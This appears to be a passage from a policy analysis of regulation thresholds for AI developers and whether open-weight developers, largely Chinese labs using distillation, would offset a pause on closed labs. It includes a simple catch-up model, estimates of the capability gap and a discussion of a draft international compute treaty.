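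Revenue is easier to measure, and a revenue threshold spares volunteers and small companies. But such a threshold favours open developers, as in the state laws, partly because other firms can host a published model and keep much of the revenue. The main objection is that revenue has little to do with danger. A lab with rich investors could publish a dangerous model and never earn enough to come under the law.

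A spending threshold would catch such a lab if its investors paid for enough chips and staff. It would also include the experiments behind a model, which the count of training operations leaves out. Epoch AI studied documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their stock-market listings and found that final training runs made up a minority of the two companies' compute spending. A developer that spends heavily on finding better methods would therefore be more likely to come under the law, even if its final run was small.

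A spending threshold would treat open and closed developers alike if they spent similar amounts, but at present they don't. A threshold set at Anthropic's level of spending would miss MiniMax and Z.ai, and one set at their level could cover many companies that make nothing dangerous. More seriously, a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, misses developers that build strong models cheaply. A company that copied its rivals' methods and distilled their models might spend too little to reach the threshold. Regulators would also have to rely on private companies' accounts, which foreign developers might not provide.

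A threshold based on the number of users would focus attention on models that affect many people. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists a model's reach among the criteria for systemic risk in reports by the EU's Joint Research Centre. But developers of open models can't count the users of private copies. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one company may download a model repeatedly and another may download it once to serve a million customers. Counting only a developer's own customers would make open models seem much less widely used than they are.

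The number of users also doesn't measure the danger of misuse, since a single group with a private copy could carry out a serious attack. It suits harms that grow with the audience, such as biased answers or political manipulation, better than it suits help with weapons.

Combining compute with capability tests would avoid some of these problems. A law could require developers to notify the regulator and arrange tests once a model passes a low compute threshold. The test results, rather than compute, would then determine which models face more demanding duties. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 operations would cover Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b as well as the larger models. The threshold would be the same for open and closed models, but developers planning to publish weights would need to complete the tests before release.

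A lower threshold would make more developers pay for tests, including some whose models turn out to be harmless. It would still miss strong models trained with even less compute. Regulators would have to keep reviewing the threshold, or allow themselves to apply the rules to individual models below it that perform unexpectedly well.

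## Whether open developers would replace slowed closed labs

A pause that stopped closed labs from training stronger models but exempted open developers would probably still delay progress at the frontier, though by less than the length of the pause. In 2026, open-weight models have mostly trailed the best public closed models by about four to eight months. The size of the delay depends largely on how fast open developers could advance with no closed lab ahead of them, which nobody has yet seen.

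### The two arguments

People who expect open developers to replace slowed closed labs argue that exempt developers would keep training until they passed the level at which the closed labs stopped. Customers would follow them, so the closed labs would lose their lead and the world would gain little time. The argument is usually about China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, the former White House adviser David Sacks called data-centre bans and regulation "how you lose the AI race", according to the newsletter debatearguments, which disagrees with him. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap with the U.S. had shrunk to a few weeks.

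The opposing argument is that open developers move quickly because closed labs go first. They train on closed models' outputs, copy ideas that closed labs have shown to work, and sell to customers who learned from closed products what AI could do. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, notes that some people who warn that China will overtake the United States also say that Chinese labs copy American models. If Chinese labs do copy them, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty.

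*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026 by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI), calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, quoted in Just Security, makes the weaker claim that distillation is part of the reason for their rapid progress.

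Both views can be true if Chinese labs would use distillation to catch up and their own research to go further. But their success at catching up would then be weak evidence that they could lead.

### A model of catching up

Suppose closed labs stop training stronger models for T months. Open models start G months behind, and open developers advance at a fraction r of the pace at which the frontier moved before the pause. Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by T months of progress. With it, the closed labs stand still and open developers gain rT months of progress, but they need the first G months of that just to draw level. The frontier therefore loses

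L = T − max(0, rT − G)

months of progress. With T = 24 and G = 6, the loss is 6 months if r = 1 and 18 months if r = 0.5. The table gives the loss from a 24-month pause for other values. All these figures are illustrative.

| Pace of open developers | G = 4 | G = 6 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| r = 0.75 | 10 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| r = 0.5 | 16 months | 18 months | 22 months |
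| r = 0.25 | 22 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Open developers catch up after G/r months, so substitution does not reduce the effect of a shorter pause. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If open developers had been exempt, six months behind and working at full speed, they would have caught up just as a six-month pause ended.

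Longer pauses delay the frontier by G + (1 − r)T. If r = 1, extending the pause from two years to five adds no delay, because open developers have already taken over. If r = 0.5, each extra month of pause delays the frontier by half a month.

A single value of r is too simple if following is easier than leading. Suppose open developers advance at full pace until they catch up with the closed labs, then at half that pace. With the same T and G, they catch up after 6 months and make 9 months of progress in the remaining 18, so the frontier ends up 15 months behind where it would have been.

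The model assumes that the closed labs stop training. If a rule only stopped them from releasing models, they could keep improving them in private, and the true frontier might advance as fast as before. The model also leaves out what happens after the pause. The closed labs would still have their chips and staff, and could study everything open developers had published, so they might make up some of the lost time.

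### How far behind open models are

The best estimates of G in 2026 come from Epoch AI; CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre; AISI, its British counterpart, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months |
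| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4-Pro, overall capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

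The LessWrong analysis sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. This gap is much larger on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. That suggests some open developers have trained on public test material or tuned their models to it. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

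The sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up. AISI thinks they are, based on the gap of 6 to 10 months it measured in hacking for most of 2025. According to the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Kimi K3 is a good test because many people thought it had caught up with the best closed models. According to Axios, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models at hacking. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable closed models managed to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network,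 Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

The two institutes call these results preliminary and do not convert them into a lag in months. They switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for the tests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public versions might therefore find a smaller gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that the model is at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-model developers.

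Nearly all these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, but a pause would begin at today's frontier. If closed labs have recently made an unusually large jump, open developers could need longer than the measured gap to repeat it. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April.

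The comparisons also mostly leave out models that closed labs have not released. Labs test models internally before launch and keep some for selected partners, so the true gap in development is larger than the measured one. If the best internal models were 3 months ahead of the public ones, a measured gap of 6 months would mean a true gap of 9, and at r = 1 the pause would delay the frontier by 9 months.

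Open developers outside China have usually been further behind closed labs than Chinese ones have. On the podcast Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated that Chinese open models were four to six months behind closed models and American open models eight to nine months behind, although a new American release had come close to the Chinese range. If a slowdown also bound Chinese developers, exempt American ones would therefore have a larger gap to close.

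### Chips, money and ideas

Open developers have far less computing power than the leading closed labs. Ho considers whether they could make up for this by inventing better methods, copying the leading labs' methods, or training on the outputs of those labs' models. Only inventing better methods could put an open developer ahead, and Ho doubts that labs with little compute have an advantage there. Developing new methods requires large experiments, and the leading labs pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed many of the main advances, including reasoning models and the basic design of modern language models.

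Copying a rival's method helps, but even a developer that understood it on the day of release would need to train a new model, which might take three months. If the leading labs paused, open developers would eventually run out of new methods to copy and would have to run more failed experiments themselves. Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but doesn't rule it out if someone makes a major breakthrough.

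Some Chinese developers were just as doubtful. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that in January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Lin said American companies were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research while Chinese ones were stretched thin. He was assuming that the American companies would keep going, so his estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

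Chip controls are the main reason to expect a low r for Chinese developers. Anthropic describes democratic countries' lead in compute as substantial, but acknowledges that Chinese labs' models are close behind in quality. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips could widen the compute gap. But if American closed labs paused their largest training runs, cloud companies would look for other customers, and an exempt American open developer could rent capacity that had been too expensive or already taken.

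Open developers are also limited by money. Z.ai raised $560 million and MiniMax raised $620 million when they listed their shares in January, far less than the budgets of the leading American labs. American open models also depend heavily on a few sponsors. Lambert called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November a major setback for these models, although Nvidia still has a commercial interest in supporting them.

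A brake on closed labs could ease this shortage by sending customers and investors to open developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March, users had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. These versions add languages and specialised skills, but few of their makers could afford to train a new frontier model. Companies that host the models would also keep part of the new revenue. So r might rise during a long pause, but probably not within the first few months.

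### Distillation as dependence

The September advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes how they used resellers to get around regional blocks and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It says distillation made their development much faster and cheaper, but does not estimate by how much, so it gives no value for r.

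Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the models it lists, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not within the stated period. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

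China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Its Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That may be true, but it doesn't show how much Chinese companies rely on distillation.

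Technical critics had addressed that question before the advisory appeared. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Chinese labs use distilled data mainly to give a model its first examples of good reasoning, and that the largest gains come afterward, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had trained a version of R1 with reinforcement learning and no starting examples, though it worked less well. Chinese labs could also pay experts to write examples, as American labs do, but Beren thinks they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

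In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert likewise expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so losing access to it may do little harm. Lambert sees more value in distillation when developers train a model for a new field, such as advanced physics problems on which American labs are far ahead.

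Kimi K3 became the main example in this dispute. The advisory says Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee joking that the company had trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. The joke leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first available. Counting from then, Moonshot had five weeks, which is still very little time, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 outputs late in training, but it is more plausible that it used outputs from older Claude models.

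The critics make a good case that Chinese labs would keep improving without American models, but they do not show that these labs would improve as fast. Ho roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several times over, a large saving for a developer short of chips. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expects the abilities of distilled models to hold up less well as American companies get better at blocking distillation.

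A pause in training would not immediately remove this help. If customers could still use existing closed models, open developers could keep distilling them until they reached about the same level. After that, they would gain less from distillation. A pause that also took closed models off the market would slow open developers sooner, but it would push more customers towards open models.

Open developers also depend on one another. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how a Western developer could lawfully learn from Kimi when building its open model Inkling, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models this way. If Beijing stopped open releases, exempt Western developers would lose one of their best sources of models to learn from. Overall, the evidence suggests that r is below 1 once open developers have caught up with closed labs, but it isn't enough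 to estimate r precisely.

### Why use can shift without leadership

Open models gained users rapidly in 2025 but didn't take the lead. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through its service. Liu reports that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use there in late 2024 to nearly 30% in peak weeks of 2025. Their average over the year was about 13%. Closed models kept about 70% of the total. Liu calls this a share of downloads, but OpenRouter counts tokens, and people can't download closed models.

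These figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers comparing models and prices. Ho notes that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. The figures also leave out open models that companies run on their own machines, so they can either overstate or understate the use of open models. Figures for June and July 2026 show further growth on another gateway, with little effect on Anthropic's share.

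Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company with many routine tasks could switch to DeepSeek even if it knew a closed model was more capable. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis uses a small Qwen model alongside Claude Opus 4.6 because the Qwen model is limited enough that they have to supervise its code more closely.

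A developer takes the lead only by training the strongest model, however many users it has. Open developers have so far trailed the leaders. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release, when OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and never less than four.

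If closed labs are slowed to prevent misuse, users switching to open models can matter even if open developers don't take the lead. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result suggests that a model well behind the frontier could already help attack a small, poorly protected company.

### Whether exemptions change what developers release

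No developer is known to have published a model's weights to qualify for a legal exemption. The best-known changes in release policy have had commercial causes. Baidu had kept its models closed, then opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open release in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and planned to offer open versions only later. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases, according to Ho.

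OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b just after the EU's duties for AI developers began, but the timing is weak evidence that the EU's exemption for open models prompted the release. The exemption excuses OpenAI from some documentation for the model, but OpenAI has to prepare the same kind of documentation for its closed models anyway.

Laws have influenced openness in other ways. Meta excluded the EU from its multimodal Llama licences and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment there. American chip controls, by contrast, may have encouraged openness in China. Webster notes that a lab short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies do the serving. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Liu that openness also protects against sanctions, because customers could keep using a published model if the United States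 cut off its developer.

The fear of distillation that the Manhattan Institute describes gives American labs a strong reason to stay closed, and an exemption from paperwork would not outweigh it. An exemption from a ban on training would matter far more, because it would determine whether a lab could keep competing. We can therefore infer little from the absence of cases so far about how labs would respond to a rule that actually slowed them down. Some would probably promise to publish their models if that were enough to let them keep training.

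### How pause proposals would bind open developers

In July, after the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). If Washington slowed only American companies, Chinese open developers would not have to slow down unless Beijing acted too.

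The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that is meant to solve this problem. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model.

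These limits apply during training, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. All six open-weight models in the previous section are above the main limit, or very probably are. For instance, gpt-oss-120b used nearly five times the compute the draft would allow. In the catch-up model, a treaty that worked would push r close to zero, and a 24-month pause would delay the frontier by almost the full 24 months.

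MIRI's draft could not recall weights that were already public. People could still fine-tune Kimi K3, and training it on five million answers from a stronger model would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, which is below the limit for existing models. To limit such progress, the draft would also ban research that would make training much more efficient or easier to hide.

It would have countries place groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in monitored facilities. This could affect those who host models as well as those who develop them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a host using those chips would need at least 20 just to hold the model. A compressed copy or a smaller model could run on fewer chips and stay outside the monitored facilities.

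### Enforcement, China and concentrated power

Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to find secret training runs, which gets harder as training methods improve. If developers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, they could stay below the limits or use fewer chips than inspectors track. MIRI accepts that such advances could weaken its proposed agreement, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt one. Open developers would be easier to police than secret closed projects in one respect, because they publish their models, and a model much stronger than any from before the pause would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

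Critics also fear that China would cheat or refuse to join. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese government to catch up. An American pause without China would put that lead at risk, and how soon depends on G and r. Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger measures against loss of control over AI. Beijing might agree to a pause if it feared the technology or expected to fall further behind, but it would have less reason to agree if its labs were about to take the lead.

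An exemption for open developers would make an agreement easier for China to accept, but it would defeat much of the agreement's purpose. Chinese labs could keep training as long as they published the results. American closed labs would have to stop or publish too, and the strongest models would then be open-weight, so nobody could withdraw them.

The last objection is that a universal pause would protect whoever was ahead when it began. Under MIRI's limits, a company could keep selling a closed model trained with more than 10^25 operations, while a newcomer could not train its own with a tenth of that. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay defended open models partly as a way to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and a ban on training new ones would remove that check. Supporters of a pause can reply that the leaders may extend their lead faster without one. Ho expects them to use their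 best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same.
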